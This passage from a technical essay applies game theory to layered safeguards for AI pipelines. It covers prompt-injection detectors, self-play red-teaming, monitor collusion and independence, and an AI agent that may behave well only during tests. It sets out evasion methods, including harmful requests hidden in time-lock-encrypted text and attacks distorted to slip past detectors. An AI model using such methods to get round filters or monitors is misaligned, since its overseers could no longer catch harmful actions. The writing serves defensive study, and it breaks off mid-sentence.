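These results are another reason to check an invoice's bank details against company records instead of adding a second language model that reads the same summary. Yang tested only pattern-matching rules, so the case for a record lookup is inferred from the difference in mechanism, not measured directly.

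### Shared failure modes, and what "independent" should mean

The same worry applies to the techniques developers use to make the models themselves safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They conclude that a technique whose weaknesses differ from the others' may deserve more research than a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

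To see which weaknesses overlap, they assessed seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions that could defeat a technique. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies train models today:

- training on human ratings
- training on AI ratings
- training a strong model on a weaker one's labels.

All three techniques could fail if a model learns early on to fake good behaviour, if narrow later training causes broad misbehaviour, if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, each condition is like an input that is hard for all three, so combining them adds less protection than their number suggests. Dung and Mai also list extreme or sudden growth in capabilities as a failure mode for all three, but the overlap is looser because very high capabilities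 are the problem for training on human ratings, while sudden jumps are the problem for the other two.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge, with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activations. In their assessment, the only failure mode that clearly affects both is that training may generalise badly. This failure mode affects six of the seven techniques.

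This argument rests on judgement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. A list of shared failure modes has no probabilities, so it cannot be used to calculate phi. Two techniques might share five failure conditions that never arise, or just one that arises every day. The assessments are also unsettled. The technique of iterated amplification is listed in their summary table as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their discussion says it may be prone to both.

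Some safety proposals rely on independent AI models, for example to monitor one another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asks what precise definition of independence these proposals need in order to work. It treats this as an open problem in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda.

How much another filter adds depends on what the pipeline has to withstand. Separate development and separate contexts can make two filters' errors independent on any given input. The filters in the email example met this condition, and their joint miss rate was still 6.8%. For accidental faults, the company needs the filters' errors to be independent across its whole traffic, or it needs to measure the joint rates and use those. A low average miss rate offers little protection against a sender who seeks out the hard inputs. Protection then depends on whether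 any input gets past every filter. If the components might cooperate against their owner, independence also has to rule out collusion, the topic under which AISI lists its question.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar confusion in how researchers measure diversity. Researchers can attack two safeguards separately to learn which requests are vulnerable behind both, or send the same prompts to both to learn whether they fail on the same input. Neither method predicts what an attacker can achieve against the whole stack, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend attacking the stack itself and treating an estimate built from its parts as a best case.

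### Block on any alarm, or only when filters agree?

The pipelines considered so far block an item if any filter flags it, but a pipeline can also require filters to agree before it blocks. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the same choice for organisations that approve projects. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, in which any one unit can approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. A pipeline that blocks on any alarm is a hierarchy, since every filter must pass an item, while one that blocks only when all filters agree is a polyarchy.

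*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees, which accept a project if enough members vote for it, and works out the best committee size and level of consensus. For filters, the corresponding choice is how many alarms to require before blocking an email. The table compares these choices for the running example. In the last column, the same tenth of harmful emails is hard for every filter to catch. False alarms are independent across filters in every column.

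| Rule for blocking | Cost per 10,000, independent misses | Cost per 10,000, shared hard emails |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 695 | 695 |
| Two filters, either flags | 985 | 1,100 |
| Two filters, both flag | 405 | 290 |
| Three filters, any flags | 1,414 | 1,522 |
| Three filters, at least two flag | 128 | 257 |
| Three filters, all flag | 543 | 306 |

Overlapping misses make the either-flag rule worse and the both-flag rule better. Under the both-flag rule, an email gets through if either filter misses it, so fewer harmful emails get through when the filters miss the same ones. For two filters with fixed error rates, the costs of the two rules add up to twice the single filter's cost, here 1,390, so any change in the overlap raises one rule's cost and lowers the other's by the same amount.

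Overlapping false alarms have the opposite effect. If they also have a phi of 0.64, the either-flag rule costs 799 and the both-flag rule 591. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate tests, the safeguards refused many of the same harmless prompts, so a company should measure overlap on harmless traffic as well as harmful. If misses and false alarms both overlap completely, the second filter changes nothing and every two-filter rule costs 695.

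With three filters, requiring two alarms is the cheapest rule in both columns. Moving to it from the both-flag rule saves 277 when misses are independent, but only 33 when shared difficulty makes them dependent. The company should leave out the third filter if running it costs more than it saves. Sah and Stiglitz likewise weigh the gain from further evaluation against its cost.

A company may want to let through as little harmful email as possible while blocking at most 5% of harmless email. The two-out-of-three rule meets that limit, blocking under 1% of harmless email. It lets through 2.8% of harmful email if the filters' misses are independent, but 9.3% if the filters share the hard tenth, which is barely better than the single filter's 10%.

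Such a company could instead keep the either-flag rule and make each filter less sensitive. With two filters and independent false alarms, each could have a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. Each filter would then miss more harmful emails, but if the misses were independent, the pair would still beat a single filter as long as each missed less than 32%. With a phi of 0.64, that limit falls to 14%, which leaves little room to make a filter less sensitive when it already misses 10%.

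A pipeline can require both filters to agree before blocking a message only if the first filter's block isn't final. Requiring agreement also makes it easier for a hostile sender to get a message through, because fooling one filter is enough. If either filter could block the message alone, the sender would have to fool both.

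## What changes when the sender adapts to the filters?

The calculations so far have mostly fixed the share of harmful emails at one in a hundred. A sender who knows how the filters behave will change that share. Suppose the sender of each email decides whether to make it harmful. The sender gains 1 if a harmful email gets through and loses 1/19 if a filter catches it, perhaps because the sender must then set up a new supplier account. The sender gains nothing from a harmless email. The company's losses and the filters' error rates stay the same, and the filters err independently.

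### Solving the invoice game

No fixed rule for the handoff filter is stable. If the filter ignores its alarms, 10% of harmful emails get through. The sender then gains about 0.05 per harmful email on average, so it makes every email harmful. If the filter blocks on every alarm, only 1% get through, and the sender loses about 0.04 per harmful email, so it stops sending them. But then every alarm is false, so the filter does better by ignoring its alarms again.

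Economists call this an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) shows that the basic version has only one equilibrium, in which both sides randomise, so some violations always remain.

In the invoice game, the input filter blocks on every alarm and the handoff filter blocks on a share $b$ of its alarms. A harmful email gets through with probability $x = 0.10\,(1-0.9b)$. The sender is willing to randomise only if harmful and harmless emails pay the same, which requires

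$$x - \frac{1-x}{19} = 0.$$

This gives $x = 5\%$ and $b = 5/9$. The handoff filter, in turn, is willing to randomise only if passing an item after an alarm costs as much as blocking it. If the sender makes a share $p$ of emails harmful, that condition is

$$20\,p\times 0.10\times 0.90 = (1-p)\times 0.95\times 0.05,$$

so $p$ is about 2.6%. The input filter has no reason to randomise. At this rate of harm, an email that sets off its alarm has a 32% chance of being harmful, and one that doesn't has a 0.3% chance. The company's expected cost is about 0.100 per email, or 1,001 per 10,000.

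When the harm rate was fixed at 1%, the handoff filter's best strategy was to ignore its alarms. This no longer works when the sender adapts, because the sender would respond with more harmful email until acting on the alarms became the better strategy again.

Each side's odds depend on the other side's payoffs. If the company raises the sender's loss from getting caught from 1/19 to 1/15, the handoff filter needs to block only 42% of its alarms, but the sender still makes 2.6% of emails harmful and the company's cost is still 1,001. Doubling the company's loss from a missed email cuts the harm rate to 1.3%, because blocking at the handoff filter is then worthwhile on weaker evidence.

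### Why commitment helps

Now suppose the company can fix the handoff filter's blocking rate in advance and let the sender learn it. This makes it a Stackelberg game. If the rate is slightly above 5/9, harmful emails lose the sender money on average, so the sender stops sending them.

| Per 10,000 emails | Harmful emails sent | Harmful emails that get through | Harmless emails blocked | Total cost |
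|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment (equilibrium) | 257 | 13 | 744 | 1,001 |
| Commit to ignoring handoff alarms | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Commit to blocking on every handoff alarm | 0 | 0 | 975 | 975 |
| Commit to blocking on just over 5/9 of them | 0 | 0 | 764 | 764 |

With commitment, the cost per email falls from about 0.100 to 0.076, although the filter blocks at almost the same rate as before. Without commitment, the filter blocks on its alarms only if enough of them are real, so some harmful email has to keep arriving. A company that has committed to blocking does so even when few alarms are real. Randomising matters too, since committing to block on every alarm saves only 26. Blocking on 5/9 of the alarms already deters the sender, and blocking on the rest would only stop 211 more harmless emails.

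*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small game with the same pattern. The leader earns 1 if both players move at once, 2 by committing to a single action, and up to 2.5 by committing to a probability for each action. The follower has to see the probabilities but not the action drawn. In the invoice pipeline, a sender may know that the handoff filter blocks on 56% of its alarms, but must not be able to find out in advance which emails it will block.

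Conitzer also explains that commitment doesn't help in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The best odds to commit to are the same as the equilibrium odds and earn the same payoff. Commitment helps in the invoice game only because that game isn't zero-sum. A wrongly blocked invoice costs the company 1 and gives the attacker nothing.

Announcing the policy isn't enough to secure the gain, because the company would be strongly tempted to abandon the policy later. Once it works, every alarm is false, so a team that judges the handoff filter by the share of its alarms that are real will see a score of zero and switch it off. The commitment is more credible if changing the rate needs approval from someone who isn't responsible for blocked invoices.

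Senders also have to learn the rate, and most will have only a rough estimate of it from their own blocked emails. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) reviews a debate on this problem. Early papers questioned whether a leader benefits from committing to a single action when the follower's view is noisy, but later papers found that the leader keeps the advantage by committing to a probability for each action.

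Deterrence also depends on the penalty for being caught. If the penalty is below 1/99, even blocking on every alarm won't deter the sender, because 1% of harmful emails still get through. If it is 1/9 or more, the input filter alone can deter the sender, and the company's cost falls to 500. Correlated misses make deterrence harder. If the handoff filter caught only half of what the input filter missed, it would have to block on every alarm to hold the sender's success rate to 5%.

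Finally, most real senders would never attack. Suppose only a share $h$ of emails come from people who would. Deterring them costs 764 per 10,000 emails whatever $h$ is, because the filter blocks honest suppliers' invoices at the same rate. Ignoring the handoff alarms and letting these senders attack costs $500 + 19{,}500\,h$. Deterrence is cheaper only if $h$ is above about 1.4%. At the 1% used earlier, tolerating the attacks is cheaper, at 695. A company that mainly wants to prevent harm may still prefer to pay the extra 69 for deterrence.

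### Inspecting with limited resources

Inspection games also cover the case of a human reviewer who, unlike a filter, can't examine every email. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspectee sees each inspection and chooses when to break the rules.

Suppose a company can review payments on only one of the next two days, and that a successful theft earns the thief as much as a failed one costs. By von Stengel's formula, the company should review the first day with probability 1/3. It should usually save its review for the second day because a thief who waits can steal safely once the review has been used. Whether the thief steals on the first day or waits, the expected gain is a third of the value of a successful theft.

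If the inspector can commit to these odds, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Once they run out, nothing deters a violation. A company with a daily quota of human reviews should therefore hide how many are left, which von Stengel's inspector can't do. The inspector's best schedule also suits filters because it doesn't depend on whether earlier violations succeeded, so an inspector can follow it without learning about the thefts it missed.

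In a pipeline, the company also has to choose which components to monitor. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) studies a defender who places a few detectors in a network such as a city's gas pipes. Each detector covers the components near it. The defender wants to detect as many attacks as possible, and the attacker wants as many as possible to go undetected. When the attacker can spread attacks across the network, both sides randomise in every equilibrium, and every component has some chance of being monitored.

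The detection rate is bounded by two counts: the smallest number of detector positions that together cover every component, and the largest number of components that can be chosen so that no position covers two of them. Suppose a chain has six handoffs and a reviewer can watch any two neighbouring ones. Three positions cover the chain, and no position covers more than one of the first, third and fifth handoffs, so both counts are three. A reviewer who chooses among the three positions at random detects an attack with probability 1/3. An attacker who chooses at random among the first, third and fifth handoffs can keep the reviewer from doing better. A company that wants to detect two attacks in three needs two reviewers.

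Dahan and colleagues also prove that the best inspection plan doesn't depend on how many attacks the attacker can launch, as long as that number is below the second count, so the company can plan without knowing the exact number. But in their model, detectors never miss an attack on a component they cover, so a reviewer who misses some attacks would do worse than these figures.

Stackelberg security games also account for targets that differ in value. The defender commits to odds of protecting each target, and the attacker sees these odds before picking a target. Suppose a fraudulent change of bank details is worth 10 to an attacker, a duplicate invoice is worth 5, a failed attempt is worth 0, and one reviewer can check only one of the two. The reviewer should check bank details two-thirds of the time and duplicates one-third, which leaves the attacker an expected gain of about 3.3 from either.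 If the reviewer always checked bank details, the attacker could submit a duplicate invoice and gain 5.

US agencies have used such games to schedule air marshals, Coast Guard patrols and checks at Los Angeles airport. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them to oversee AI in three ways: auditing the human feedback that companies train models on, dividing reviewers among fields such as medicine and coding before a release, and deciding which model should handle which task. For audits, the paper shares Brown and colleagues' cautious assumption that attackers see the defender's policy, because annotators can often work out whose ratings get rechecked.

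Kim and colleagues report no experiments, and the difficulties they list are serious. The defender needs to know how much harm each failure would do, which is much harder to estimate for a corrupted rating than for an attack on an airport terminal. They also say it is unclear how to represent tasks made of several dependent steps as targets. Such tasks are the usual case in a pipeline, where an attack on the reading model helps the attacker only if the acting model carries out the result.

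### Detecting someone who is trying to look normal

So far the sender has chosen only whether to attack, but a sender can also change the attack so that it looks more like an ordinary email. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) starts from the standard Neyman–Pearson detector, which catches as many attacks as possible while keeping its false-alarm rate below a set limit. The paper then adds an attacker who alters messages before they reach the detector and incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of distortion. In the invoice pipeline, the penalty might be that a heavily disguised instruction is less likely to work on the reading model.

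Their passive detector doesn't know about the attacker and keeps its old rule. The attacker leaves normal messages alone and makes the harmful ones fall less often in the region that triggers an alarm. If the detector would catch a share $P$ of undistorted attacks, solving the attacker's problem gives a new detection rate of

$$\frac{P\,e^{-1/\lambda}}{P\,e^{-1/\lambda}+1-P}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a filter that catches 90% in testing catches 55% in use. Its false-alarm rate doesn't change, so a team that watches only false alarms won't notice the drop. As the penalty for distortion approaches zero, the detection rate falls to zero.

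Their proactive detector expects distortion and works out what a message implies given how an attacker would have changed it. It does better than the passive detector but worse than a detector that faces no attacker, because the attacker responds by blending the two kinds of message. A filter's score on a fixed test set is thus an upper limit on what it will catch once senders adapt. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that layered safeguards were also weaker against attacks designed for layers than against conventional attacks.

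An adapting sender can also exploit a fixed threshold by staying just below it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) finds that in most cases the defender should randomise over several thresholds instead of using the single best one. It also shows that the defender needs to consider only rules that set a threshold on the attacker's reward from an attack. With 20 possible attacks, that leaves 21 rules instead of about a million.

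### Training against an attacker that learns

Real attacks come in far too many forms for anyone to write down the game and solve it, so developers approximate it by training a defender and an attacker against each other.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) considers a sender who adapts to a filter that detects prompt injection. Building on an earlier method, the filter tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then gives it the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction hidden in the text. Because detection depends on the model following such instructions, DataSentinel trains it to follow them more readily.

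The training is a minimax problem, in which the defender minimises the loss that the best attack can cause. It alternates between searching for injected instructions that get past the detector and still take over the model it protects, and retraining the detector on those instructions. Across seven tasks and nine existing attacks, the detector had a false-alarm rate close to zero and a miss rate of at most 7%. The earlier method had false-alarm rates of up to 10%, and miss rates of up to 21% on computer-optimised attacks.

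The detector also remained effective against three attacks designed to adapt to it when the injected task differed from the protected model's own task, but it was less effective when the two were the same. This gap is serious for the invoice pipeline, because the reading model's job is to report payment details and a thief can write a false account number into the invoice. That text contains no instruction for the detector to follow, so the detector will probably repeat its key and pass the email.

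Other researchers train the protected model itself. In 2025, Liu, Jiang and colleagues introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, 2026). The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look harmful, and the defender answers it. A separate judge model scores the answer, and what one side gains the other loses. Including harmless requests prevents the defender from winning by refusing everything.

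Their theorem is that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. The defender can always refuse, and a refusal scores zero, so the defender's equilibrium score is at least zero. If some prompt led to a score below zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the game would not have been in equilibrium.

Each step depends on an assumption. Training has to reach an equilibrium, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues accept is hard in practice. A refusal has to score exactly zero, which means it is safe but of low quality. An answer counts as "safe" if the judge model scores it zero or higher, even when that score is wrong. The theorem also doesn't guarantee usefulness, because a defender that refused every prompt would satisfy its conclusion.

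When the defender's answers vary, the guarantee covers only their average score. *MAGIC* extends it to each answer by requiring subgame perfection, which means the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never uses. Every answer the defender might give then scores at least as well as a refusal. But this result follows almost directly from assuming a perfect defender with a safe fallback, and according to the paper, computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models.

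The measured results are good, but far from the guarantee. The table shows Self-RedTeam's effect on three Qwen2.5 models that had already received ordinary safety training. The first attack column covers a fixed set of disguised harmful requests. The second covers an attacker that plans over several turns and adapts to the model's answers.

| Model size | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
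|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 87% → 54% | 88% → 62% | 99% → 97% |
| 7 billion | 86% → 49% | 88% → 80% | 99% → 98% |
| 14 billion | 74% → 37% | 76% → 66% | 99% → 97% |

For the two larger models, the gains are much smaller against the adaptive attacker. Still, letting the attacker learn during training does help. After training against a fixed set of attacks, the 14-billion-parameter model let through 51% of the fixed test attacks, compared with 37% after self-play. Self-play also produced a more varied attacker, which used no tactic in more than 30% of its attacks, while an attacker trained against a defender that never changed used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks.

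Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to treating the interaction between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is no use to a real attacker. In their game, AdvGame, the attacker wins by getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. They train the attacker and defender as separate models, as MAGIC does, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is unsafe as a defender.

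AdvGame's more realistic payoffs weaken the theoretical guarantees. The proof for Self-RedTeam doesn't carry over because it requires the attacker's and defender's payoffs to be directly opposed. Paulus and colleagues show that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium, but only if training can set each model's response to every input separately. In a real network, changing one response also changes others.

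### When no outside filter can work

All of this assumes that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in a way a better filter could detect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this assumption does not always hold. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

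The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The standard example uses

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Whoever made $n$ knows the primes and can use them as a shortcut. Anyone else has to square a number $t$ times in a row, and the assumption is that no faster method exists, even with many computers working in parallel.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The encrypted request looks like random bits, so the attacker feeds it to a language model in place of the random bits the model needs to choose its words. The resulting text reads as naturally as a harmless prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter can't decrypt the request because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

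In the invoice game, an alarm from such a filter gives no information about whether an email is harmful. If the filter flags 5% of harmless emails, it will also flag about 5% of these harmful ones. Two such filters together would let through about 90% of them, and the company could deter the sender only with a penalty more than nine times the gain from a successful email.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived. An ordinary model doesn't search its input for puzzles, so the theorem doesn't show that filters fail on the models companies use now. It does rule out a general guarantee that a fast filter can protect any model without access to its internals. Two further versions of the theorem cover even filters slower than the model, but they assume that the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use. These versions are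 relevant if a component might be working against its owner.

They also prove that a malicious model can produce harmful answers that no efficient output filter, which checks the model's answers, can tell from safe ones. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, criticise the definitions behind this theorem. The proof changes the model and the standard of harm together, so that an answer counts as harmful if it contains a hidden message that can be read only by using the new standard. Villa and colleagues argue that this contradicts a basic requirement of their own framework, that a system should give acceptable answers when nobody is attacking it. They also find it unclear what the numerical harm scores mean, since only whether a score is above zero seems to matter.

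This criticism applies to the theorem about outputs, not the one about prompts. Villa and colleagues even cite the earlier paper when they say that a filter may have to be about as complex as the model it checks. That is a problem for the common design in which a small filter that needs little compute screens prompts for a large model.

Ball and colleagues also note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, for example when a payment goes to an account that doesn't match the company's records.

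## How can filters with one goal coordinate without sharing what they see?

Two filters with the same goal can still duplicate each other's work. If both look for the same kind of attack, a sender can use a different kind. The filters can avoid this by agreeing on a plan beforehand, without exchanging messages about individual emails.

Game theorists call this an adversarial team game. The team's members share one payoff but hold different information, and whatever the team gains, the adversary loses. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguish three cases:

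- Members who never communicate have to randomise separately. The separate strategies with the highest guaranteed payoff are called a team-maxmin equilibrium.
- Members who communicate only before play can draw a joint plan at random, and each then follows its own part. The best way of doing this is a team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation.
- Members who also communicate during play can report what they see to a mediator, which recommends an action to each.

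If $u$ is the team's payoff, $\sigma_i$ member $i$'s strategy, $\mu$ a probability distribution over joint plans and $\tau$ the adversary's strategy, the first two cases solve

$$\max_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n}\min_{\tau}u(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n,\tau)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\mu}\min_{\tau}u(\mu,\tau).$$

More communication never lowers the team's payoff. The invoice game doesn't fit this form exactly because wrongly blocked invoices mean it isn't zero-sum. The theory fits best when false alarms are negligible, as in the next example.

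### Three kinds of harm and two filters

Suppose a harmful email contains false bank details, a duplicate invoice or an instruction to leak data. Each of two filters has time to check an email for only one of these, but never misses what it checks for. The pipeline blocks an email if either filter flags it. The sender knows how the filters choose what to check for, but not what they will choose for a given email, and sends whichever kind of harmful email is most likely to get through. If the filters' choices were fixed, they would catch nothing, because the sender would use a kind that neither filter checks for.

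If each filter chooses uniformly at random, it skips any given kind with probability 2/3. Both skip it with probability 4/9, so they catch 5/9 of harmful emails, or 55.6%.

They do better by dividing the work. Let the input filter check for bank details with probability $v$ and for duplicates otherwise, and let the handoff filter check for leaks with probability $v$ and for duplicates otherwise. They catch false bank details with probability $v$, and leaks too. A duplicate gets through only if neither filter checks for it, which has probability $v^2$. The sender has no favourite when

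$$v=1-v^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\approx 61.8\%.$$

No other separate plan beats this. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the probabilities that the input filter and the handoff filter skip kind $k$. Each filter skips two of the three kinds, so the $a_k$ add up to 2, and so do the $b_k$. If every kind gets past both filters with probability at most $t$, then $b_k$ can't exceed $t/a_k$ or 1. For $t$ below one half, the sum of these limits is largest when the $a_k$ are 1, $1-t$ and $t$, which gives $t+t/(1-t)+1$. Since the $b_k$ add up to 2, this sum must be at least 2, which requires $t^2-3t+1\le 0$. So $t$ is at least 0.382, and the filters can't guarantee more than a 61.8% chance of catching every kind.

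With a shared random draw, the filters pick one of the three kinds to leave out, and each checks for one of the other two. Each kind is then checked two-thirds of the time. Two checks can't do better, since a sender who picks a kind at random will avoid both at least a third of the time. To share the draw, the company could give both filters a secret key and have each compute the draw from the key and the email's ID number. The filters then don't need to communicate while they work, but a sender who gets the key can avoid both checks every time.

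Uniform choices are also a Nash equilibrium if the sender chooses uniformly too. Neither filter can raise the catch rate above 55.6% by changing only its own odds, but the two would catch 66.7% of that sender's emails if they changed together so that they never checked for the same kind. Two teams that each tune their own filter could therefore get stuck at 55.6%.

The value of a shared draw depends on how the pipeline combines flags. If it blocks an email only when both filters flag it, separate choices catch at most 1/9 of harmful emails, while a shared draw that sends both filters to the same kind catches 1/3. Celli and Gatti show that the ratio between the shared and separate results can grow without limit as games get larger. In their example, the team wins only if every member picks the same action as the adversary. With three members and three actions, the team wins one game in 27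 by choosing separately and one in three with a shared draw. In random games, however, they found that the loss from not communicating was extremely small, so a company should work out the gain for its own pipeline before building a shared draw.

Communication during play can add much more. If the reading model could recognise the kind of harm and signal it to the filters, they would catch everything. Celli and Gatti use the term "spy" for a team member who only observes and reports.

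A shared draw can also hide the meaning of a message that the adversary can read. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one team member sees a coin and publicly announces heads or tails. A teammate and an opponent then both guess the coin, and the team wins if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. Without a shared draw, the team wins a quarter of the time, because any announcement that helps the teammate also helps the opponent. If the team members use a secret shared draw to decide whether the announcement will be true or reversed, the teammate always guesses right and the opponent is right only half the time, so the team wins half its games. Filters could encode their warning labels the same way if senders can see the labels.

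### A team as one forgetful player

Carminati and colleagues prove that a team is equivalent to a single player with imperfect recall, who forgets some of its earlier moves or observations. To turn a team into one player, they give all the members' information sets to a coordinator. Choosing one of the coordinator's complete plans at random is equivalent to the team making a shared random draw, while randomising separately at each information set is equivalent to the members choosing separately. To turn a player with imperfect recall into a team, they assign each of the player's information sets to a different member.

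This fits pipelines that call one language model at several stages, each time with a new context. The calls share weights and a goal, but none has access to another's input. The three catch rates correspond to three ways of writing the prompt, assuming the model chooses the option with the best odds available to it.

| Prompt at the two filter stages | Harmful emails caught |
|---|---|
| Identical, with no mention of the stage | 55.6% |
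| Names the stage | 61.8% |
| Names the stage and includes a shared secret random number | 66.7% |

In the first row, the two calls are in the same information set, so they must use the same odds. Uniform odds are best here, because the sender would exploit any kind that the model checks for less than a third of the time. Telling the model which stage it is at closes more than half of the gap between the first row and the last.

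### How hard it is to find the best plan

Communication makes both filtering and planning easier. If members can communicate throughout the game, the team acts as one player with perfect recall. Celli and Gatti show how to find the team's best plan in this case in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the game. If members can communicate only beforehand, or not at all, finding the best plan against a single adversary is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

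Carminati and colleagues prove that when the filters face a second team, such as a group of colluding senders, the problem is $\Delta_2^P$-complete if the members of each team share a random draw and $\Sigma_2^P$-complete if they randomise separately. Computer scientists believe that problems complete for these classes are harder still.

Recent work tries to keep the calculation small when the members' information is not too different. *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) replaces the team with a coordinator who knows only what every member knows. Because the coordinator doesn't know a filter's signal, it issues a "prescription" with one action for each signal the filter might have, such as "block after an alarm, pass after a quiet signal". The coordinator never forgets anything, so standard methods for two-player games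 apply, but the converted game can be exponentially larger than the original.

The 2026 paper reduces this growth. It tracks the coordinator's belief, here meaning the set of points where the game might be. Different histories often lead to the same set, and from there the coordinator faces the same choices, so the method stores each set once. If the original tree has $|H|$ points and at most $b$ actions at each, the number of links in the new structure is at most

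$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1},$$

where $k$ measures how unequal the members' information is. When all members have the same information, $k$ is 1.

By the paper's definition, $k$ is 3 for the invoice tree, which has two private signals. For a chain of ten such filters, $k$ is 19 and the bound is about 3.5 billion times the size of the tree. If each filter forwards its own signal and all the earlier ones, $k$ falls to 1 and the bound to 9 times the size of the tree. Forwarding signals therefore makes a long pipeline easier to analyse, as well as improving its decisions. Both figures are upper limits, and the actual structure may be much smaller. The method also requires every player to know how many moves have been made, which excludes a model that has no information about which stage it is at.

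### When the sender knows something the team doesn't

A sender may have private knowledge that affects the team's best plan, such as how many fraudulent emails are on the way. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 5%, and the company can't tell which. The input filter blocks on every alarm, and the company has to decide how often the handoff filter should do the same. Regret is the extra loss from the company's choice compared with the best choice for the true rate.

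| Share of handoff alarms that lead to a block | Cost per 10,000 at 1% harm | Cost per 10,000 at 5% harm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 695 | 1,475 | 449 |
| All | 985 | 1,026 | 290 |
| 61% | 872 | 1,201 | 177 |

A company that is 90% sure of the lower rate minimises its expected cost by ignoring the alarms, while one that wants to minimise its worst-case cost acts on all of them. Minimising the largest regret gives a compromise whose cost is never far from that of the best choice.

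Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, apply this idea to teams. In their main example, a blue team searches for a flag whose location only the red team knows. A Bayesian plan relies on estimated probabilities for each location, which red may be able to change. In a minimax-regret equilibrium, blue minimises its largest regret over all locations, and red, who knows the location, plays its best response. For a fixed red strategy, let $V^*(\theta)$ be the best payoff blue could get if it knew the location $\theta$, and let $R$ be blue's largest regret. Then blue's expected payoff is at least

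$$\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,V^*(\theta)-R$$

for every probability distribution $\mu$ over the locations.

This plan can put too much effort into unlikely cases. Aggarwal and How therefore add a limit $\delta$. If a group of cases has a total estimated probability of at most $\delta$, its probability must stay at or below $\delta$. The rest of the probability can move freely.

A game with three hidden cases, estimated at 25%, 70% and 5%, illustrates the difference. The Bayesian plan always uses the best action for the 70% case. The plain minimax-regret plan chooses the best action for the 5% case with 39% probability. With $\delta$ at 15%, the team drops that action and splits its play between the best action for the 25% case and one that does fairly well in both common cases. Across distributions that keep the third case at or below 15%, this plan has the highest average payoff, 0.735, compared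 with 0.696 for a plan that maximises the worst-case payoff. But its worst-case payoff is lower, at 0.435 compared with 0.627, so a company mainly worried about disasters should prefer the worst-case plan.

The limit on rare cases makes sense when something outside the opponent's control keeps them rare, such as difficult terrain around a possible flag site. Assuming this limit is dangerous for email, because a sender who discovers that the filters neglect a rare kind of attack can quickly make it common.

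For large games, Aggarwal and How train the two teams with reinforcement learning. Their exact method for finite games stops only at an equilibrium, but the learned version may stop before reaching one because it measures regret against the best strategies found so far instead of the best possible ones, and so may understate the regret.

### A component that can't tell a test from the real job

Forgetting makes coordination harder for filters, but a company can use it against a component that it doesn't trust. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a principal deciding whether to deploy an AI agent that may be misaligned. If the agent knows when it is being tested, it can behave well in the test and badly afterwards, which makes the test useless. The principal therefore runs $N$ tests that look exactly like the real task and wipes the agent's memory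 after each one. This puts the tests and the real task in a single information set, so the agent has to behave well with the same probability $p$ in all of them.

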